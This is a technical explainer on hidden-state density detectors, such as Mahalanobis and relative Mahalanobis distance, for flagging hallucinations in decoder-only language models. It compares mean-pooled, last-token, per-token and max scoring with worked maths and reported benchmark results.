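# Which token positions and layers to score with hidden-state density detectors in decoder-only language models

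## What does a hidden-state density detector measure, and which choices does it leave open?

A hidden-state density detector is a statistical test for doubtful output from a large language model, including hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the supplied source text does not support. As the model writes, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The detector's user collects hidden states from reference text, fits a probability distribution to them (usually a multidimensional Gaussian), and measures how far the hidden states of new text lie from the bulk of the reference, treating a large distance as a warning.

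Density detectors appeal largely because they add little running time. Many rival methods generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods of this kind added 315 to 700% to the running time, compared with 5 to 8% for the paper's own distance-based scores. However, a density detector needs the model's hidden states, so outsiders can run it only on models whose weights they can download. Most of the direct evidence on decoder-only models comes from open-weight models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters.

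### One vector per token and layer

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, starts with one vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In each layer, an attention block and a feed-forward block compute updates and add them to that vector, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Only the final layer's hidden state feeds the output directly. A matrix turns it into one score per vocabulary entry, and those scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

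A detector has to reduce many hidden states to one or a few scores. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the widely used Llama design, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A 100-token response from this model produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted mixture of the layer below's outputs at other tokens. In a decoder, those weights are zero for every later token. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before converting scores to weights. A hidden state at position 20 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 20.

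The choice of token position limits which errors a detector can find. Take the response "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and died in Paris." The first half is right, but the second is wrong, since she died in a sanatorium at Passy in the French Alps. No hidden state up to "Warsaw" can reflect the word "Paris", which has not been generated yet. The state at the second "in" yields the probabilities for the next word, so it may carry signs of an uncertain choice, but it does not contain the word itself. "Paris" enters the computation one position later. Only the state at the full stop can draw on the complete sentence, and even that state may keep no trace of a mistake made several tokens earlier, because the vector has a fixed size and is used mainly to help predict what comes next.

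### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the user has gathered $N$ hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ from one layer, each with $d$ numbers. This is the reference set. Two quantities summarise it:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely each coordinate varies (on its diagonal) and how each pair of coordinates varies together (off the diagonal). The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new hidden state $h$ is then

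$$\mathrm{MD}(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance, but the detector literature mostly omits the square root. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks deviations in directions where the reference states vary a lot and magnifies deviations in directions where they vary little. It exists only if the reference set contains more than $d$ vectors, which means at least 4,097 when $d=4{,}096$.

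Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let the mean be $(0,0)$, let both coordinates have variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.8, so that they tend to rise and fall together. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ lie equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 1.41. The inverse covariance is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and it gives $(1,1)$ an MD of $0.4/0.36\approx1.1$, but $(1,-1)$ an MD of $3.6/0.36=10$. Neither coordinate of the second point is odd taken alone. The combination is odd, because in the reference data a high first coordinate goes with a high second one.

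How large is a large MD? It helps to rotate the axes so that they line up with the directions in which the cloud is longest and shortest. MD then becomes a plain sum, a form that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, use to study where the method fails:

$$\mathrm{MD}(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{l_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $l_k$ is the deviation along direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the reference states in that direction. If $h$ comes from the fitted Gaussian, the terms are independent squares of standard normal variables, and each term has mean 1 and variance 2. Their sum, MD, therefore has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In the two-dimensional example, MD has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and about one draw in 150 reaches 10. With 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation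 is about 91, so a score of 4,100 is ordinary.

The word "density" refers to the probability density of the same Gaussian. The negative log of this density at $h$ equals a constant plus half of MD, so ranking hidden states by MD is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted distribution.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian, so $d$ and $\sqrt{2d}$ are only rough guides. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the method's uneven results on image models to vectors whose lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian. Rescaling every vector to length one improved detection across 44 models. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that in text generation, the encoder's states form several clusters. A single mean can then fall between clusters, where no actual text lies.

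### Subtracting a background

Summing over thousands of directions can hide a change confined to a few. If a faulty token shifts the hidden state in just a few directions and adds 60 to its MD, the increase is easy to miss, because ordinary scatter in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 91. In 2021 Ren and colleagues documented this problem in an image classifier that had to separate familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones. The two groups differed along the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions contributed about as much to the total for one group as for the other, and there were enough of them to obscure the difference.

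Their remedy was the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which measures the same vector against a second, broader Gaussian and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h)=\mathrm{MD}(h)-\mathrm{MD}_0(h)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_0$ uses the mean and covariance of a background set. The two Gaussians' contributions cancel in directions where they agree, so the RMD depends only on the directions in which the reference set differs from text or images at large. If the background in the small example has the same mean, variance 1 in both coordinates and no correlation, both points have $\mathrm{MD}_0=2$, so their RMDs are about −0.9 and 8. A negative RMD suggests that the vector fits the reference set better than the background, and a positive RMD suggests the reverse.

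For language models, the background is usually a large web corpus such as C4, a collection of English text from Common Crawl. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) swapped one background corpus for another in a translation task and found very similar results, so the choice of corpus may not matter much.

### How the experiments keep score

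AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-error. For example, if five answers score 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2, and the ones scored 9 and 5 are wrong, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair but 5 and 7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

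The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rewards a detector for throwing out bad answers early. One discards answers in order of uncertainty and tracks the average quality of those that remain. With the same five answers, the share of correct ones runs 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.80. A perfect ranking would discard both wrong answers first and average 0.87. Random discarding stays at 0.60 on average. PRR compares these areas:

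$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}\approx\frac{0.80-0.60}{0.87-0.60}\approx0.75$$

PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, whereas AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. The two scales are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports both for tests on Llama 3 8B. On trivia questions, a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a PRR of 0.65. On school mathematics problems, a score built from attention weights did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a PRR of −0.02, where a negative PRR means worse than discarding answers at random.

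Both measures depend only on the ranking of the scores, so the baseline of roughly 4,096 in a high-dimensional MD does not affect them as long as every score comes from the same layer and the same kind of vector.

### From unfamiliar images to wrong answers

The method began as a test for unfamiliar input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers. They fitted one mean per image class with a single shared covariance, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. The basic version used the penultimate layer, just before the classification step. A fuller version scored several depths of the network and combined the results with a logistic regression. At each depth they averaged the features over the whole picture before measuring, to save computation.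 For a network trained on everyday objects and shown house numbers, going from the penultimate layer alone to the combination raised AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984. (In this line of work the "errors" in the definition of AUROC are unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the model handles them correctly.)

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer encoders, to sort requests to a dialogue system by intent, and used MD to detect requests that matched no known intent. On a dataset with 150 intents, RoBERTa with MD reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's top probability. They also tried a version with one mean for all classes, which performed about as well. Text generation needs this version because free text has no classes.

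This work measured distance on the last-layer vector of a special marker at the start of the text, according to *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022). That makes sense in an encoder, where attention runs in both directions and the first position can draw on the whole sentence. In a decoder-only model, the first position can draw only on itself, so the nearest equivalent is the last token.

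Chen and colleagues replaced the marker's vector with an average over all tokens and all layers, which raised mean AUROC over four benchmarks from 0.967 to 0.993. Most of the gain came where the style or source of the text changed. With short film-review sentences as the reference and longer reviews as the unfamiliar text, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.98. With news on unseen topics, where the subject changed but the style did not, it rose only from 0.834 to 0.838. An average over a whole text seems to capture the kind of text much better than its subject, so it may be poorly suited to finding a single wrong fact.

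In 2022, Ren and colleagues extended this approach to generated text, using encoder-decoder models, in which one network processes the input and another writes the output. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over either the input tokens or the output tokens, then computed the MD or RMD of the average. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, RMD on the output separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, had an AUROC of only 0.424.

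On BBC articles alone, the rank correlation between output RMD and human ratings of the summaries was 0.05, against 0.26 for perplexity. When the test also included unfamiliar sources, RMD had the higher correlation, 0.39 against 0.30. RMD helped identify poor summaries of unfamiliar input but was of little use on familiar input. The paper nevertheless predicts that the method will also work on decoder-only models.

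Vazhentsev and colleagues tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The training data of general-purpose models is enormous and mostly unpublished, so there is no obvious "familiar" text to fit the detector to. They built the reference set from tokens in the models' own responses, keeping only responses that passed a correctness check. A large distance then means that a hidden state is unlike those behind correct answers, which is closer to what a user wants to know, but the reference set now needs correctness labels. Averaging the hidden states before measuring distance, as earlier work had done, mostly ranked responses no better than chance.

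### Four choices

Applying the formula to a decoder-only model requires four choices that the formula does not specify.

One choice is which token positions to score. The detector can score the last token, every generated token, or a subset such as names and dates. In the Curie sentence, the error is at "Paris", but the hidden state at the full stop can draw on all the preceding tokens.

The choice of layer is also open. In a 32-layer model, each token has 32 hidden states, and each layer has its own mean and covariance. Earlier work on text generation used the last layer, while research on decoder-only models has increasingly favoured the middle ones. A detector can also score every layer and combine the results.

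When scoring more than one position, the user can either average the hidden states and measure one distance, or measure a distance for each token and average the distances. The reference set must consist of averaged states in the first case and single-token states in the second.

The last choice is whether to judge a whole response, a claim, or a span. Ideally, a response-level detector would flag the whole Curie sentence, a claim-level detector would accept the birthplace and flag the place of death, and a span-level detector would flag only the word "Paris". The smaller the unit, the fewer hidden states the detector can average over, and the more it matters which tokens it scores.

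## How do mean-pooled, last-token and per-token scores differ mathematically?

At any one layer, a response of $n$ tokens has $n$ hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$, with average $\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$. Detectors commonly score them in one of these ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean-pooled score:}\quad & (\bar h-\mu_{\text{avg}})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{avg}}^{-1}\,(\bar h-\mu_{\text{avg}})\\
\text{last-token score:}\quad & (h_n-\mu_{\text{last}})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{last}}^{-1}\,(h_n-\mu_{\text{last}})\\
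\text{per-token scores:}\quad & (h_t-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h_t-\mu)\quad\text{for } t=1,\dots,n
\end{aligned}$$

Mean-pooled and last-token scoring each give one distance per response. Per-token scoring gives $n$ distances, which the user can inspect individually or combine. Vazhentsev and colleagues average them and call the result the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD), or ATRMD when they average RMDs.

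The choice also affects how much reference text the user needs. Each response supplies one averaged state and one last-token state, so with $d=4{,}096$ either score needs at least 4,097 reference responses for an invertible covariance matrix. A response of $n$ tokens supplies $n$ single-token states, so 82 responses of 50 tokens could be enough for the per-token covariance, although a stable estimate needs many more.

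### Averaging before or after measuring distance

Suppose for the moment that the mean-pooled and per-token scores share one mean $\mu$ and one covariance $\Sigma$. Each token's deviation from $\mu$ splits into the deviation of the response's average and the token's own deviation from that average:

$$h_t-\mu=(\bar h-\mu)+(h_t-\bar h)$$

Putting this into the formula for MD and averaging over the tokens gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is a multiple of $\sum_t(h_t-\bar h)$, which is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. This leaves

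$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{MD}(h_t)=\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t-\bar h)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h_t-\bar h)$$

The left side is ATMD. On the right, the first term is the distance of the averaged state, and the second is the average squared distance of the tokens from that averaged state. Mean pooling discards the second term. Factory quality control uses the same split. JMP, a statistics package, divides the variability of a batch of measurements into the distance of the batch mean from its target and the variability within the batch, according to its documentation.

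The spread term, which mean pooling discards, usually makes up most of ATMD. If the $n$ tokens are independent draws from the reference Gaussian, ATMD is $d$ on average and the pooled term is $d/n$, so the spread accounts for 98% of ATMD in a 50-token response.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) built a toy case in *AP-OOD* where familiar and unfamiliar text differ only in the spread of their tokens. Every sequence has two tokens with two coordinates each. In a familiar sequence, one token lies near $(1,1)$ and the other near $(-1,-1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In an unfamiliar sequence, they lie near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both average to roughly $(0,0)$, so no mean-pooled score can separate them. Computed with the mean and covariance of the familiar tokens, ATMD is about 2 for a familiar sequence and about 201 for an unfamiliar one, while the pooled term is about 0.5 for both.

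A mean-pooled score can also be high when every token is ordinary. Suppose that both tokens of a new sequence lie near $(1,1)$. Each token is ordinary, so ATMD stays at about 2: the pooled term rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but the spread falls by the same amount. A mean-pooled score with its covariance fitted to familiar averages would jump from about 2 to about 400, because no familiar sequence has an average near $(1,1)$. A response that keeps repeating one kind of sentence might have this pattern of ordinary tokens in an unusual mixture.

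For RMD, the identity applies to both of the distances that go into the subtraction. The average of the per-token RMDs is therefore the RMD of the averaged state plus

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t-\bar h)^{\top}\left(\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)(h_t-\bar h)$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the background covariance. This extra term can be negative. If the reference and background covariances are equal, it vanishes, and the order of averaging makes no difference.

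### Fitting the covariance to averages

In practice, the mean-pooled score uses a covariance fitted to averages, which vary less than single tokens do. If the tokens are independent, the average of $n$ of them has covariance $\Sigma/n$, and the mean-pooled score becomes

$$n\,(\bar h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar h-\mu)$$

This has the same form as the statistic in MathWorld's *Hotelling's T^2 Test*, which tests whether a sample's mean differs from a given value. The factor $n$ brings the typical score back up to $d$, but it only scales the pooled term and doesn't recover the lost information about spread.

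Refitting also makes the score depend on length. Suppose all the reference responses have 50 independent tokens and $d=100$, so a typical response scores about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A 10-token average has five times the variance of a 50-token average, so its expected score is 500 even if nothing is wrong with the response. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect should be milder, but a mean-pooled detector may still partly rank responses by how short they are. The expected ATMD is $d$ at any length, although scores for short responses vary more.

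### One unusual token among fifty

To compare how much each score reacts to a single bad token, suppose a response has 50 independent tokens whose hidden states have 100 whitened dimensions. Whitening rotates and rescales the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated, which makes MD the squared length of the vector. Suppose also that an error shifts one token's state by a vector of squared length 100.

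The token's own score normally has mean 100 and standard deviation $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$. The shift adds 100 on average, or about 7 standard deviations.

ATMD rises by $100/50=2$. Averaging 50 independent scores has reduced its standard deviation to $14.1/\sqrt{50}=2$, so it moves by 1 standard deviation.

With mean pooling, the average state moves by one fiftieth of the shift, a movement with squared length $100/2{,}500=0.04$. Refitting multiplies this by 50, so the score also rises by 2. The score is a single distance in 100 dimensions, so its standard deviation is still 14.1 and the rise is only about 0.14 standard deviations.

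The mean-pooled score would rank a response with such an error above a clean one about 54% of the time (an AUROC of 0.54), compared with 76% for ATMD. The shifted token's own score would almost never get this ranking wrong, but using it requires knowing which token to look at. The last-token score changes in this example only if the shifted token is the last one.

Spreading the same total shift over the whole response reverses the order. If every token shifts by the same vector, with squared length 2, the squared lengths again add up to 100.

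| Score | One token shifts by squared length 100 | All 50 tokens shift the same way by squared length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled, refitted to averages | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Average of per-token scores (ATMD) | 1 | 1 |
| One shifted token's own score | 7.1 | 0.14 |

*Change in expected score, in standard deviations of the score for a clean response.*

ATMD changes by the same amount in both cases because it depends only on the total. Mean pooling does better when many tokens move together. If $r$ of the $n$ tokens shift by the same vector, the mean-pooled score moves $r/\sqrt{n}$ times as many standard deviations as ATMD does. In a 50-token response, the two scores move equally, measured in standard deviations, when about seven tokens share the shift.

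This fits the earlier results on encoder and encoder-decoder models, where averaged states worked well for detecting an unfamiliar source or style. A change of style probably affects most tokens in a similar way, while a wrong date may affect only a few, if it changes the hidden states at all.

### What changes when tokens are correlated

Tokens in a real response are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and a prompt, and each state can draw on the ones before it. Averaging therefore removes much less of the noise than it would with independent tokens. In a simple model where every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the average of 50 tokens has 0.51 times the variance of a single token, compared with 0.02 times if the tokens were independent.

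With the same single shifted token as before, the mean-pooled score now moves by less than 0.01 standard deviations. ATMD moves by about 0.27 instead of 1, because the 50 token scores are correlated, which makes their average noisier. The shifted token's own score still moves by about 7. The spread term, which mean pooling discards, would move by about 2 on its own, because subtracting the tokens' average removes what they have in common. In this model, the spread term therefore detects a single shifted token better than the full ATMD does.

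Correlation between token states can also help. Attention passes information forward, so an error at one token may change the states at many later ones. If those changes point in similar directions, the shift spans many tokens and the case moves towards the right-hand column of the table. Real responses probably lie between the two columns, but we can't determine where from the formulas alone.

### What the last token can inherit

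The usual argument for scoring only the last token also relies on this forward flow. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that the final token of a reasoning step can attend to every earlier token in that step, so its state may summarise the whole step.

How much of an earlier token's shift reaches the last token depends on the attention weights. Suppose that one attention head copies states forward unchanged, and that the shifted token again has a shift of squared length 100. If the last token spreads its attention equally over all 50 tokens, it receives one fiftieth of the shift, with squared length 0.04, and its score hardly changes. If it gives half its attention to the shifted token, it receives half the shift, with squared length 25, and its score rises by about 1.8 standard deviations. The last token can therefore receive an error signal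 almost intact, but only if it attends strongly to the shifted token. It may not, because the model learned its attention pattern in order to predict text.

Information can also reach the last token indirectly, moving to an intermediate token in one layer and on to the last token in a later one. In a two-layer model with three tokens, information from the first token has three routes to the third token's final state: directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through the second token. Information from the second token has two routes, and information from the third has only one, which is to stay in place. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds that under certain assumptions, as the number of layers grows without limit, the last token's final state comes to depend only on the first input token. In real models, a learned preference for recent tokens has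 the opposite effect.

Long texts cause a further problem for last-token scores. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the last-token states of two different sequences can become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. If two long answers differ in one early fact but end in nearly the same state, no distance computed from that state can separate them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a related problem in which transformers tend to mix information from different tokens too thoroughly, especially with greater depth and longer input. These results concern limits and tendencies, so they may not matter much for a 50-token answer, but they suggest that last-token scores are safer for short texts than for long ones.

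Vazhentsev and colleagues note that earlier work recommended the last or first generated token, and they doubt that either suits every task. In a decoder-only model, the first generated token's state can reflect a difficult prompt but not a later factual error.

### Taking the maximum

If errors sit at single tokens, an alternative to averaging is to score a response by its highest per-token distance. In the 50-token example, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of clean responses, the maximum detects about 96% of the responses with a shifted token, compared with about 10% for ATMD and between 1% and 2% for the mean-pooled score.

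Taking the maximum produces more false alarms on longer texts, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each clean token has a 1% chance of exceeding it, a clean response of 50 independent tokens has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, and a response of 500 has a 99% chance. To keep the rate at 1% per response, the threshold must rise from 136 for a single token to about 158 for 50 tokens and 169 for 500. In this example, the detector would still catch about 90% of errors in 500-token responses, because a shifted token scores about 200 on average.

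Distances for real hidden states can have much heavier tails than the Gaussian predicts, so a correct but rare name could easily score higher than an error. The maximum score also grows with response length. Its median for clean responses rises from about 134 at 50 tokens to 148 at 500, so it tends to rank long answers as more doubtful than short ones unless the user corrects for length.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) uses a maximum where this problem does not arise. It monitors robot controllers that produce a fixed number of tokens for each planned sequence of actions, and it scores each plan by its highest per-token MD, with a separate mean and covariance for each position. For the smaller of the two controllers tested, this did better than one shared Gaussian on all six real-world tasks. On one task, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect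 detector) from 0.74 to 0.98. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each position is less suited to text, because tokens at the same position in different answers have little in common.

A compromise is to average only the few highest scores, as in HaMI, a hallucination detector that learns from labelled responses. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) analyse HaMI in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* and propose a network that computes learned features for every token, then keeps the highest value of each feature across the response. The resulting vector can combine evidence from several tokens, whereas the maximum of per-token distances comes from just one.

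Fujikawa and Sato prove that maximum pooling gives a squared training gradient larger than mean pooling's by a factor of order $(n/s)^2$ when only $s$ of the $n$ tokens are informative for a feature and the rest contribute exactly zero. For one informative token in 50, $(n/s)^2$ is 2,500, the same factor by which averaging shrank the squared shift from 100 to 0.04. The theorem applies to trained classifiers and has little bearing on distance scores, because an ordinary token's MD varies around $d$ instead of being zero.

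### Learning how to weight the tokens

AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, learns an aggregation between the mean and the maximum. It starts by writing the MD of an averaged state as a sum over directions:

$$\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(w_j^{\top}\bar h-w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jw_j^{\top}=\Sigma^{-1}$$

One valid choice is to point each $w_j$ along one axis of the reference cloud and divide by the standard deviation there, which gives the sum over axes from the previous section. AP-OOD then replaces the plain average $\bar h$ with a separate weighted average for each direction, in which token $t$ has the weight

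$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{n}\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}h_s)}$$

This is a form of attention, with $w_j$ as the query. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the tokens that score highest along $w_j$. At $\beta=0$ all the weights equal $1/n$, and with $d$ directions the method reduces to the mean-pooled MD.

Suppose one token in 50 has the value 10 along some direction and the other 49 have the value 0. The plain average is 0.2. The weighted average is about 2 at $\beta=0.25$, 7.5 at $\beta=0.5$ and almost 10 at $\beta=1$. With a large $\beta$, the weighted average therefore behaves much like the maximum along each direction. Because it gives more weight to high values than to low ones, capturing a shift toward low values requires using the opposite direction.

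The method replaces $\mu$ with the same kind of weighted average over all reference tokens. It learns the $w_j$ by minimizing the distances of reference texts, with a penalty that keeps the $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. Training needs no examples of unfamiliar text, but Hofmann and colleagues used some to choose $\beta$ and the other settings.

The experiments tested whether the method could recognise text unlike the model's training data. The summariser and the translator are encoder-decoder models, and Pythia-160M is a small decoder-only model.

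| Model and text scored | AUROC, mean-pooled MD | AUROC, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser, input | 0.884 | 0.989 |
| Summariser, output | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Translator, input | 0.710 | 0.748 |
| Translator, output | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| Pythia-160M, input | 0.678 | 0.867 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts, the share of unfamiliar summariser inputs that were wrongly accepted fell from 40% to 5%. The gains for the translator were much smaller, and AP-OOD did worse than mean pooling when scoring the output on legal texts. On Pythia, perplexity reached 0.776, which was better than the mean-pooled MD but worse than AP-OOD. AP-OOD adds a modest amount of computation. It took 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts, compared with 0.5 for the mean-pooled MD and 28 for the summariser's encoder alone.

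Varying $\beta$ gives the clearest evidence that the weighting matters, because the rest of the method stays the same. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.25 increased AUROC on the summariser's inputs from 0.84 to 0.99. On its outputs, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 increased AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

However, the results do not show that AP-OOD detected the unfamiliar texts through single odd tokens. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected the weights on a few generated summaries, they found it hard to trace the unfamiliarity to any one token or small group of tokens. They also did not compare AP-OOD with the plain average of per-token distances, which solves their toy case without learned weights. All of these tests measured detection of unfamiliar text, so they do not show whether learned weights would help find false statements in the output of a decoder-only model fifty times the size of Pythia-160M.

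## Which token positions work best for judging a whole response?

For an ordinary decoder-only model, the best-supported way to judge a whole response is to measure a distance for every generated token, average the distances, and fit the detector only to responses that have passed a correctness check. Almost all the evidence comes from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and it is less clear-cut than the headline results suggest, because the experiments that favour per-token scores also changed the reference set. Last-token scores have support mainly in special cases, such as one-token answers and models trained to give a verdict at the final token.

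### Per-token and mean-pooled scores on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Three call for summaries of news articles or chats, four for longer answers to medical, general-knowledge or school mathematics questions, and three for short answers, while the last, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test. Responses were limited to 256 tokens on the mathematics problems, 20 on the short-answer sets and 3 on MMLU. The researchers measured response quality by accuracy for mathematics and multiple choice. For the rest they used AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, sometimes alongside word overlap with a reference text. PRR measured how well each detector ranked the responses by quality.

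The mean-pooled detectors were MD, RMD and robust density estimation (RDE). RDE compresses the hidden states to fewer dimensions, then fits a covariance matrix that gives little weight to outliers. All three mostly had PRRs near zero (chance) or below. Using hidden states from earlier layers did not help.

GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, was the one exception. Mean-pooled scores were informative there, but they still did not beat maximum sequence probability (MSP), a simple baseline that uses the probability the model gave its own response. MSP had a PRR of 0.380 with Llama and 0.425 with Gemma. The exception is consistent with mean pooling working better when many tokens shift together, since mistaken reasoning may alter most of a worked solution, while a summary can be wrong in a single detail.

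ATMD, the average of the per-token distances, did better than mean-pooled MD on every dataset except SamSum, a chat-summary dataset where all the methods scored about the same. It usually did best in the middle layers. But per-token distances don't work well on every dataset. Even a trained regression that combined the per-token RMDs of all layers had a PRR of 0.39 with Llama on TriviaQA's trivia questions, compared with 0.69 for MSP.

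### How much of the gain comes from the reference set?

ATMD differs from the mean-pooled scores in both the order of averaging and the reference set. Its reference set contains far more vectors and includes only tokens from responses that met a quality threshold.

On five datasets, including TriviaQA and MMLU, Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only responses that exactly matched the right answer. On the other six, they kept responses with an AlignScore above 0.3. They also tested "raw" versions of ATMD and ATRMD, fitted to tokens from all responses. The raw and selected versions both score every token, so any difference between them comes from the selection. The selected versions were consistently better, with the largest gaps, 0.2 to 0.3 PRR, on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For comparison, MSP's PRR with Llama was 0.28 on TruthfulQA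 and 0.30 or 0.36 on MedQUAD, depending on the quality measure.

A small model shows why selection can matter this much. Suppose that tokens from correct and wrong responses differ along only one direction. Both groups have variance 1 there, but correct tokens have mean 0 and wrong ones have mean $m$. If wrong responses supply a share $p$ of the reference set, its mean along this direction is $pm$ and its variance is $1+p(1-p)m^2$. The expected MD of a wrong token then exceeds that of a correct token by

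$$\frac{(1-2p)\,m^2}{1+p(1-p)\,m^2}$$

| Share of the reference set from wrong responses | Expected MD of a wrong token minus that of a correct one, for $m=3$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | −2.2 |

In this model, 10% contamination removes more than half of the difference, because the mean moves towards the wrong tokens and the variance grows to include them. When wrong responses make up half of the reference set, its mean lies midway between the two groups, and MD cannot separate them. Beyond half, the detector ranks responses backwards, because the mean is closer to the wrong responses.

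Choosing the threshold seems to involve a similar trade-off. On MedQUAD, an AlignScore threshold of 0.3 worked clearly better than the alternatives. A threshold of 0.1 let in incorrect responses, and one of 0.8 excluded correct ones. The threshold made little difference on the other datasets. However, these tests used supervised scores that also included MSP, and a trained regression can partly compensate for a poor reference set.

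AlignScore both selected the reference responses and evaluated the test responses on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, so some of the gains on these datasets may reflect what AlignScore scores highly rather than what is true.

The number of reference vectors matters too. Mean pooling gives one vector per response, and most of the datasets had 2,000 training responses or fewer. That is less than half the number needed for an invertible covariance matrix with Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. A pseudo-inverse gets around this by ignoring directions in which the reference vectors do not vary. However, 2,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions then normally all receive the same MD, 1,999, so MD does not distinguish typical reference responses from odd ones. Per-token scoring largely avoids this shortage of vectors. Even TruthfulQA, with 408 training responses of up to 128 tokens, could supply about 52,000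 token vectors before selection.

A shortage of vectors probably isn't the whole explanation. Mean pooling did badly on the short-answer datasets, which had 5,000 training responses. That is enough to compute an inverse covariance matrix, though perhaps not a stable one. Mean pooling worked on GSM8k, which had only 2,000 training responses. RDE needs fewer vectors because it works in fewer dimensions, but it did no better than the other methods.

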